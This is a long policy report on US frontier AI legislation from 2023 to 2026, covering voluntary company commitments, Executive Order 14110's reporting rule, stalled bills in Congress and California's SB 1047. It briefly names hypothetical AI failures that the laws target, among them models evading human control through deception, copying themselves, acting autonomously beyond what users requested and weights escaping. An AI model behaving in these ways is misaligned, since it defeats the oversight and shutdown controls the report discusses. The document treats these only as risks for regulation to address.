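# US Frontier AI Legislation from 2023 to 2026 and Whether Binding Regulation Can Be Had

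## The claim that only law can bind AI developers, and how a legislative record can test it

Frontier AI legislation regulates the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in 2023, and state legislators then took up their own bills. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had enacted statutes on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting by October 2026. Congress had enacted nothing comparable. American law usually defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer, or a large frontier developer if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

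Many people who fear what these models may do hold that only binding external law can constrain the companies, which this report calls the necessity claim. Binding law here means a legal duty that a public body can enforce against a developer that does not consent to it. The necessity claim is about what would work, while the legislative record from 2023 to 2026 is mainly evidence about whether Americans can get such a law.

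### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from competition. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, said in an interview for BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) that if one of the large companies pulled out of the race, the others would keep going.

A company that shows restraint therefore puts itself at a disadvantage. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a developer spending more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for the computing power behind its next model. In an autumn 2023 publication by OMFIF (2023), a think tank on central banking, Akash Wasil gave the example of Company A, which needs two years to learn how to control its system and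 fears that Company B is two months behind. Company A will feel pressure to break its own scaling policy (a published commitment to hold a model back until safeguards are ready) and carry on. Wasil pointed out that Anthropic and the research group ARC had both written that a company might do this if it feared an irresponsible competitor.

The next premise is that internal rules are weak because the people they bind can change them. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were board members at OpenAI, where a nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary so that the mission would take priority over profit. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely it was this one, and that the arrangement "didn't work". They are parties to a dispute, having left after the board's failed attempt to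 remove the chief executive, and OpenAI is one case. Published policies have a similar defect. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the clauses of OpenAI's safety policy by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action. They found that the policy demands no risk evaluations and lets the chief executive reject the advice of the company's own safety group. They studied only the wording, and a company may behave better than its policy requires. The wording still supports the premise, because it leaves the decision with the people the policy is supposed to restrain.

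A law differs because it applies to all the rivals at once. Hinton wanted companies to devote 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources to studying how AI might escape control. He doubted that any company would do so alone, but thought they might not object to a common rule, since it would be "equally difficult for all of them". A two-month delay ruins Company A only if Company B does not have to wait too. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* makes the same point when it calls for enforceable standards that apply uniformly.

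Hinton drew the conclusion from these premises most plainly on BBC radio in December 2024, when he said that government regulation is the only thing that can force big companies to do more safety research. Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* reports the remarks. The premises show that a company's promises to itself are weak and that law has a property those promises lack, but they do not establish that law is the "only" thing that can work. That would also require ruling out every other pressure from outside the company, including lawsuits, insurers, customers, employees and foreign governments. Most of the published disagreement is about whether those pressures can be ruled out.

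### Who denies it, and on what grounds

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but believes companies also face pressure to act responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. The evidence is his own account, and his company profits from a reputation for responsibility. The mechanism is also more plausible for practices that cost little compared with scarce talent than for a decision to slow down. Amodei half concedes this in the earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he treats outside evaluators with employee-like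 access as something Anthropic can adopt alone, but says limits on the pace of development need coordination across the industry, some forms of which need government support. By November he was proposing legislation. He denies that only law can bind developers for some conduct, but comes close to accepting it for the most expensive kind.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects even to placing evaluators inside AI companies. He writes that bank examiners work inside banks because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without government backing, working in the same office as company staff for a fifth of the pay, will end up outmatched or applying for jobs with the company.

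Other writers would have private bodies provide the outside check. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open.

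Insurance might also bind developers, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to demand precautions first. This works only if the developer expects to be liable. Thomas thinks developers will discount the largest harms, since a catastrophe would bankrupt them before any court could collect damages, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence of that problem among the major developers. The problems it identifies instead are that competition makes developers focus on the short term and that, under present rules, a court would be unlikely to hold a developer liable for harm from interactions among many AI systems, because the cause would be hard to attribute.

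Liability is law, and much of it already exists. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, notes that once a voluntary practice becomes the industry norm, plaintiffs can cite a company's departure from it in a negligence suit, and legislators can later write the practice into statute. Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), objects that the industry's requests for a special AI regulator, for immunity from laws against collusion and for the displacement of state law would all remove AI from the law that now applies to it. So someone can believe that only law can bind developers and still doubt that it must be new law about AI.

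In *Regulating AI Development*, Steven Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, disputes the premise that law reaches every competing developer. He argues that bank supervision works because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source", and no American regulator has authority over developers abroad. He adds that doctors, farmers and software developers all gain from better models, so no administration could sustain limits on development for long. He gives no example of a frontier developer leaving a country to escape its rules. He also recommends that companies operating in the United States keep records of their safety tests and incidents open to a government body, which assumes that domestic law can bind them to some duties. His objection is stronger against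 caps on capability than against duties to disclose.

### When law is necessary but unavailable

Availability is the question of whether binding law can in practice be enacted, brought into force and kept in place, and whether this can happen in time. It is independent of necessity, because binding law may be needed even if it can't be obtained.

If law is both necessary and available, the task is to legislate, and company pledges are useful chiefly as drafts for statutes. If law is available but not necessary, legislators and campaigners can compare it with other instruments for strength, speed and cost. If it is neither necessary nor available, they would do better to work through auditors, insurers, courts and employees. If law is necessary but unavailable, frontier developers would go unconstrained even though every premise of the argument for regulation was true. People who accepted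 that argument could not sensibly plan on a statute, but they could try to change the politics, prepare society to absorb the harm, or oppose building the systems at all.

Whether only law can bind AI developers and whether such a law can pass are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* argues that Republican opposition and industry lobbying will block any federal version of California's original SB 1047, the most ambitious of the early state bills, and that self-regulation could be politically palatable instead. That may be a fair reading of Congress, but it doesn't show that self-regulation would restrain developers, and if only law can bind them, it would not. It is also a mistake to infer that a law will pass because one is needed.

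Whether binding law can be had also depends on what kind of law people ask for. Thomas proposes a law that he thinks Congress could pass, which would create a self-regulatory organization like the one that governs American stockbrokers. That organization, FINRA, writes binding rules for more than 3,000 competing firms. Statute requires the firms to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules. Thomas reasons that neither side can legislate alone, because those who want one national rule in place of state laws need the votes of safety advocates, and safety advocates cannot get enforceable rules while the industry blocks them. His plan would still need an act of Congress, so it faces the same obstacles that have stopped other federal bills.

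### How a rule becomes binding in the United States

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can draw on powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot by itself place a new general duty on private companies. The next president can also revoke it, as President Trump did with the Biden order in January 2025. A federal statute needs a majority in both the House and the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Once enacted, a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires by its own terms.

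State bills follow a similar path. A member introduces the bill, committees in each chamber amend it or let it die, both chambers pass the same text, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house in California and New York, and California's legislature has not overridden one in more than forty years. Governors are therefore veto points, people or bodies whose refusal alone can stop a bill, as are committees that decline to vote.

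Even after a state law is signed, federal law can displace it, which is called preemption. Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, although an order can direct federal lawyers to sue a state. The moratorium debated repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 was a federal proposal to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years.

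Lawmakers also have to decide whom a rule covers, and most have chosen a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Nobody can write a reliable legal definition of a dangerous capability before the model exists, but a developer can estimate computation in advance. More computation has also generally produced more capable models, and it is expensive enough that a high threshold spares small firms. A forum post, *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, adds that regulators can observe a frontier developer's spending well enough to enforce against it. The post also identifies the threshold's weakness, which is that capability spreads to cheaper models when developers train them on the outputs of larger ones, or when a company releases a model's weights for anyone to modify.

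Three more terms come from the state statutes. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in the statute. A frontier AI framework is a document that states how a developer assesses and manages these risks. State law requires the developer to publish and follow it. A critical safety incident is a listed event that the developer must report to the state.

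### Five tests of availability

A measure can fall short if it doesn't pass, requires too little, isn't enforced, doesn't last, or comes too late.

The first test, whether a bill passes, is the easiest to observe. Enactment is evidence that binding regulation can be had, and defeat is evidence against it, especially when successive bills die at the same veto point for the same reason. But the bills that pass may simply be the ones that were easy to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows the state bills to June 2026, found that the most pro-regulatory versions failed to gain traction while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The second test is therefore what the law requires. The clearest success would be a duty that developers would not have taken on voluntarily. A law that copies existing practice can still matter, because the argument for law is that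 companies can drop their practices under pressure. A statute can prevent this, but only if the company cannot rewrite the obligation when it becomes inconvenient.

A fine, a court order or a documented change of conduct under threat of either would be evidence that binding regulation can be had, and a known breach that officials did not act on would be evidence against it. An absence of enforcement cases is ambiguous, since it could mean that everyone complied or that nobody checked. A measure lasts if it survives a change of government, a court challenge and attempts to preempt or weaken it.

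Timing is the hardest to judge. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. *The AI power paradox*, a 2023 essay, had already described it as almost impossible for governments to make relevant rules at a reasonable pace. But a law can come too early. Amodei says Anthropic initially preferred transparency rules because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take, and detailed requirements might have missed them. A reasonable standard is whether the duty takes effect while the decisions it governs are still open.

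A single measure has to meet all five conditions. It is not enough if a strong bill that a governor vetoed meets some of them and a weak bill that became law meets the rest.

Three years of failure would not prove that binding law is unobtainable. The period from 2023 to 2026 covers two presidents and two Congresses, which is a small sample, and conditions changed during it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the richest AI companies as lobbying hardest for regulation by July 2026, while critics feared rules that would entrench them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Chatham House, writing about international cooperation, expects that durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once inaction is more politically damaging than agreement. If the same is true of domestic law, we would expect a long run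 of defeats whether or not a law eventually passed. The law might still come too late, because the crisis might be the harm it was meant to prevent.

One signed statute would not prove the opposite either, because it would show only that some binding duty can pass in one state under one governor. The statute might require little, the state might never enforce it, and Congress might preempt it. The claim that only law can bind AI developers calls for a stronger rule, one that still binds Company A when Company B is two months behind.

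## Voluntary commitments and the federal executive order, 2023 to January 2025

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for regulation of the AI industry at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress* reports that he proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". He also wanted pre-release testing requirements, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Licensing would require developers to get permission before releasing a covered model, a heavier duty than any that Congress or a state has since placed on frontier developers.

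Senators of both parties liked the idea of a new agency, including Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Critics suspected Altman of wanting requirements that OpenAI could meet but smaller rivals could not. The agreement was only about a principle, since nobody at the hearing had to vote on a text or decide which models it would cover. It also faded over the next three years. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that mandatory government approval before release would be disastrous, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced models that, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), explicitly prohibits licensing requirements.

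### What the companies promised

The White House turned to voluntary commitments first. On July 21, 2023, it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments, which Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes as non-binding. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

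The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws, and to have outsiders do the same. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy), and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. The remaining commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

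The commitments were unenforceable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) points out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and that the White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance. Much of the wording was also too vague to break. For example, a company that commits "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" can always point to something it has done. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, so it applied to nothing the signatories were already selling.

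The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, director of studies at the security think tank CNAS, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

Wang and colleagues later broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the 16 companies had met each one. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through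 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department.

The scores measure disclosure, and a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed anything. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies already practiced red-teaming. The scores do show that eighteen months after the first companies signed, the public could not check compliance with about half of the promises.

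### How Executive Order 14110 made reporting compulsory

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages, mostly instructions to federal agencies on matters such as privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Only section 4.2 made reporting compulsory for frontier developers. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for the national defense.

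Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from every company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

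The order also set interim compute thresholds, which Commerce could revise. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power, if the machines were in one data center with fast connections between them. A cluster running at that capacity would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so a run of that size would take some weeks.

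Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they secured the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, issued guidance on testing, the red-team requirement covered any tests a company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether the model could copy itself.

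The reporting requirement was binding law as this report uses the term, because companies had to answer whether or not they agreed. But it only required them to inform the government. The order set no standard that a model had to pass and gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release. A company that found its model could help make a pathogen would have met its duty by reporting the result.

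On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau did not propose turning this single survey into a permanent system until September 11, 2024, when it published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It took comments until October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election.

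Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it had or planned to have within the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. The bureau raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. It left the biological models to a separate survey.

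The bureau estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and require a combined 5,000 hours of work a year, which is a light burden for businesses of that size. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, contrasted the rule with the voluntary commitments. Companies that share information voluntarily choose what to share and when, whereas under the rule the bureau would choose the questions, and a company that refused to answer could face civil and criminal penalties. The maximum criminal penalty under the Defense Production Act is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prospect of prison might matter more to its executives.

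### Whether the Defense Production Act could bear this use

The Act authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including through studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce had long used this authority to survey sectors that matter to the military. In the proposed rule, the bureau argued that the government had to know which companies could build advanced models because AI was becoming integral to military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The bureau said the government also had to know whether the models were reliable, since a failure in military equipment could kill people, and whether an enemy could steal the models or use them to make weapons.

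Opponents argued that the Defense Production Act did not fit the order's purpose. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes the Act as a "Cold War–era law" for the nation's defense, while the concerns behind the order included algorithmic discrimination and the loss of jobs. That objection has more force against the order as a whole than against section 4.2, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and security. A narrower objection, that the duty applied even to developers above the threshold that never sold anything to the military and that some of the questions were about the dangers of a commercial product, is harder to answer. The Act covers those questions only if a study of industry's capacity to support defense can extend to the harm that industry might do. A challenger could also have argued that Congress intended occasional studies, whereas the order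 created permanent supervision.

The statute's wording favors the government on its basic power to collect information, because it lets the president decide what information is "necessary or appropriate". In June 2024, however, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which made the more ambitious parts of Commerce's argument riskier. The courts never settled the matter. The Institute for Law & AI read the public comments as a sign that a lawsuit was unlikely, and expected the reporting requirements to stay unless the next administration scrapped the rule. Even on the most generous reading, the power to collect information did not include a power to license, so the licensing system Altman had asked for needed an act of Congress.

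### What Congress did meanwhile

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI between September and December 2023, with executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. He said that everyone at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. In May 2024 he and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap. They proposed raising federal spending on non-military AI research to at least $32 billion a year. They also encouraged work on testing and evaluating frontier models for risks, but left Senate committees to write any legislation.

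The proposals that came closest to regulating frontier developers did not become law. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, published an outline for a licensing body in September 2023 but did not turn it into a bill in that Congress. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group introduced a bill to create a federal office that would review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. It died with all other pending bills when the session ended weeks later.

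Two milder bills got further. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar proposed that companies certify their own highest-risk systems against federal standards, and Maria Cantwell and Todd Young proposed to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills in July 2024, but neither reached a vote of the full Senate.

It is hard to say which obstacle mattered most, because there was no floor vote to record who would have opposed what. Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, so a bill needed support from both parties even before the 60-vote rule applied. Schumer's forums produced agreement that government should do something, but no common text. Among the members working on "AI legislation", some wanted licensing, some wanted voluntary standards and some mainly wanted research money. By mid-2024 the subject was also becoming partisan, and the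 Republican platform that July promised to repeal Biden's order. Neither a deadline nor a disaster put pressure on Congress to act. The law firm Hinckley Allen titled its note on the Commerce proposal *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI in Absence of Federal Legislation*.

### What ended on January 20, 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded a long list of Biden's other actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. It directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order, undo whatever conflicted with that goal, and produce an action plan within 180 days. It placed no duties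 on developers. The December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), refers back to Executive Order 14179.

The revocation ended the instructions to the Commerce Department to collect reports on training, model weights, red-team results and large clusters, and to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. But the quarterly reporting system had never started. By January 2025 the government had a proposed rule and the answers to its January 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act requires it to keep those answers confidential, so nobody outside government can judge what they revealed. No penalty for refusing to answer is publicly known, so it is unclear whether the requirement to answer was enforceable.

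The proposed rule was still at the "Final Rule Stage" in the agenda that the administration published in September 2025, more than seven months after the order behind it was revoked, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). A 2026 summary of Commerce's agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn, but the summary covers only rules that affect trade.

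The legal power to demand reports also remained after Trump revoked the order. Commerce holds its authority under the Defense Production Act through an older order, Executive Order 13603, which he left in place. The department was no longer instructed to survey frontier developers, but it could have sent them another survey at any time after January 2025.

The voluntary side of Biden's policy proved more durable. It required little of the companies, so a new president had little reason to attack it. As Wang and colleagues note, the companies' 2023 commitments remained after the revocation. The AI Safety Institute also survived, because the Commerce Department, not the order, had created it within NIST. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis toward national security. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had given it access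 to major new models before and after release, though the Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public reporting or include every frontier developer.

The order was more timely than most regulation. The government sent companies compulsory questions within three months, when, according to Commerce, the threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models in use. It was therefore asking about the next generation of models before anyone had released it. xAI's Grok 3, the first released model widely estimated to have passed 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

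The order lasted less than fifteen months, but that is weak evidence about how long a statute would last, since no president can revoke a statute alone. A finished agency rule would have been somewhat safer than the order, since an agency normally has to give notice and take comments before repealing a rule. But Congress can overturn recent rules by simple majority, and a rule completed in the last months of 2024 would have been recent enough.

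An administration can also decline to enforce a rule before repealing it. On January 15, 2025, Commerce issued a rule that, among other things, restricted the export of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Some of its requirements were due to take effect on May 15. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that on May 13 the department announced that it would rescind the rule, and that officials had instructions not to enforce it. The formal repeal was still pending that September. A federal statute could go unenforced in the same way if only the executive branch could enforce it, so its durability would depend partly on whether Congress also let states or private citizens sue to enforce it.

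## California's SB 1047 and the veto of September 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, twelve days after the Commerce Department sent frontier developers its compulsory survey. The bill went well beyond collecting information and would have made developers answerable to California for whether their models were safe to release. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

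### What the final text required

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a new model as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also become responsible for a covered model by fine-tuning one (training it further on additional data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The law would have taken effect on January 1, 2025, before any released model was widely thought to have crossed the main threshold.

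The bill's duties all related to "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

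Before training began, developers had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down fully, halting the training and every copy under their control. By then they also had to have written a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether they were following it. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm, the conditions for a shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol. Developers would publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

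Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The strongest clause barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a developer could not avoid it by using a dangerous model only in-house.

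A court would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of rivals with similar models. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with rivals could have weakened the standard in a race, if every company cut its precautions at once. But a developer could not have escaped the duty by rewriting its own policy.

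From 2026 the developer would have hired an independent auditor every year and published a redacted version of the audit report. Each year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a statement of compliance for the attorney general. The company also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, counted from when it learned of the incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

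- the model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested;
- someone stole, misused, accidentally released or gained unauthorized access to the model weights, or the weights escaped;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorization to cause or enable a critical harm.

Nobody had to be hurt for the duty to apply.

The bill would have let employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers take their concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and barred companies from forbidding this or retaliating. The protection would have covered warnings about models below the bill's threshold and about dangers that involved no violation of law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern.

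The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

The bill would have let the attorney general seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. (California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has a maximum of $1 million per violation.) These penalties would have applied only from 2026, and only when a violation had killed or injured someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that only failed to publish its protocol would have risked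 a court order and legal costs, but not these fines. Apart from employees seeking protection from retaliation, only the attorney general could have sued under the bill, so enforcement would have depended on one elected official's priorities and staff.

*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This describes the paperwork fairly but omits the bar on release and the duty of reasonable care, which would have applied regardless of the company's policy.

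### How the bill changed between February and August

Wiener's February draft was broader, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to match their performance on standard benchmarks. It would therefore have reached ever cheaper models as training methods improved, and startups and open-source developers objected that it would eventually cover them. The California Legislature had amended the bill three times by mid-April, and by June 5 it had removed the benchmark test and added the $100 million minimum.

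The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for the committee's June 18 hearing, gives the most detailed public account of the next changes. At that point a developer could still exempt itself from most of the bill by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a company cannot test a model that does not exist. The committee agreed that the procedure made no sense and deleted the exemption. Every covered model now had to be tested, which the Chamber had not wanted.

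Open-source developers feared that the shutdown duty would force them to build a kill switch into models that anyone could download. The committee rewrote the duty to exclude modified copies outside the developer's control. Several of its other changes made the bill stricter. Under the draft, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which arguably required them only to try, and the committee turned this into a prohibition. It also closed a loophole that would have let a company escape the rules by copying its model onto other machines. Finally, it made audits compulsory and allowed regulators to revise the compute thresholds starting in 2027.

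Anthropic asked for the most consequential cuts. In a July letter to Wiener, it offered to support the bill if he amended it. The company thought the science of AI safety was too young for a state to prescribe precautions, and preferred to hold developers liable if a catastrophe occurred and their precautions had been poor. It wanted the bill to drop most enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred. It also wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have written safety guidance and accredited auditors.

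Wiener accepted much of this when the Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill on August 15, and said that he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. The amendments removed the division and left a nine-member board to approve regulations that an existing agency would write. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", which is more familiar in negligence law and easier to meet. Executives would no longer risk prosecution for perjury over false statements to the state, which had been one of the startups' loudest complaints. Penalties now depended only on the cost of computing power, whereas the June text had counted all development costs except labor.

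In June the committee wanted to require developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The final bill moved the start of audits up to 2026, but a bad report would no longer block a release by itself.

The amendments did not include every change Anthropic had requested. The attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance before any harm occurred, and the bill still barred developers from releasing unreasonably risky models. But the amendments made the bill much harder to describe as a licensing system, because developers did not need permission to train or release a model.

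### Companies, investors and Congress

Six days after the August amendments, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on the bill. Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version was substantially better and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain of this. He valued the requirement that companies adopt safety protocols and be honest with the public about them, and he thought clearer liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm. The letter was not a formal endorsement, and Anthropic had helped to rewrite the bill.

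Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047. He argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, because the dangers concerned national security and a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Altman had called for federal licensing fifteen months earlier. Wiener answered that Congress had not acted, and that Kwon had not criticized a single provision of the bill. He added that leaving would not help, since the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based. The bill's definition of a developer supports him, since it depended on what a company trained and did not mention location, although a company might have challenged the bill's reach in court.

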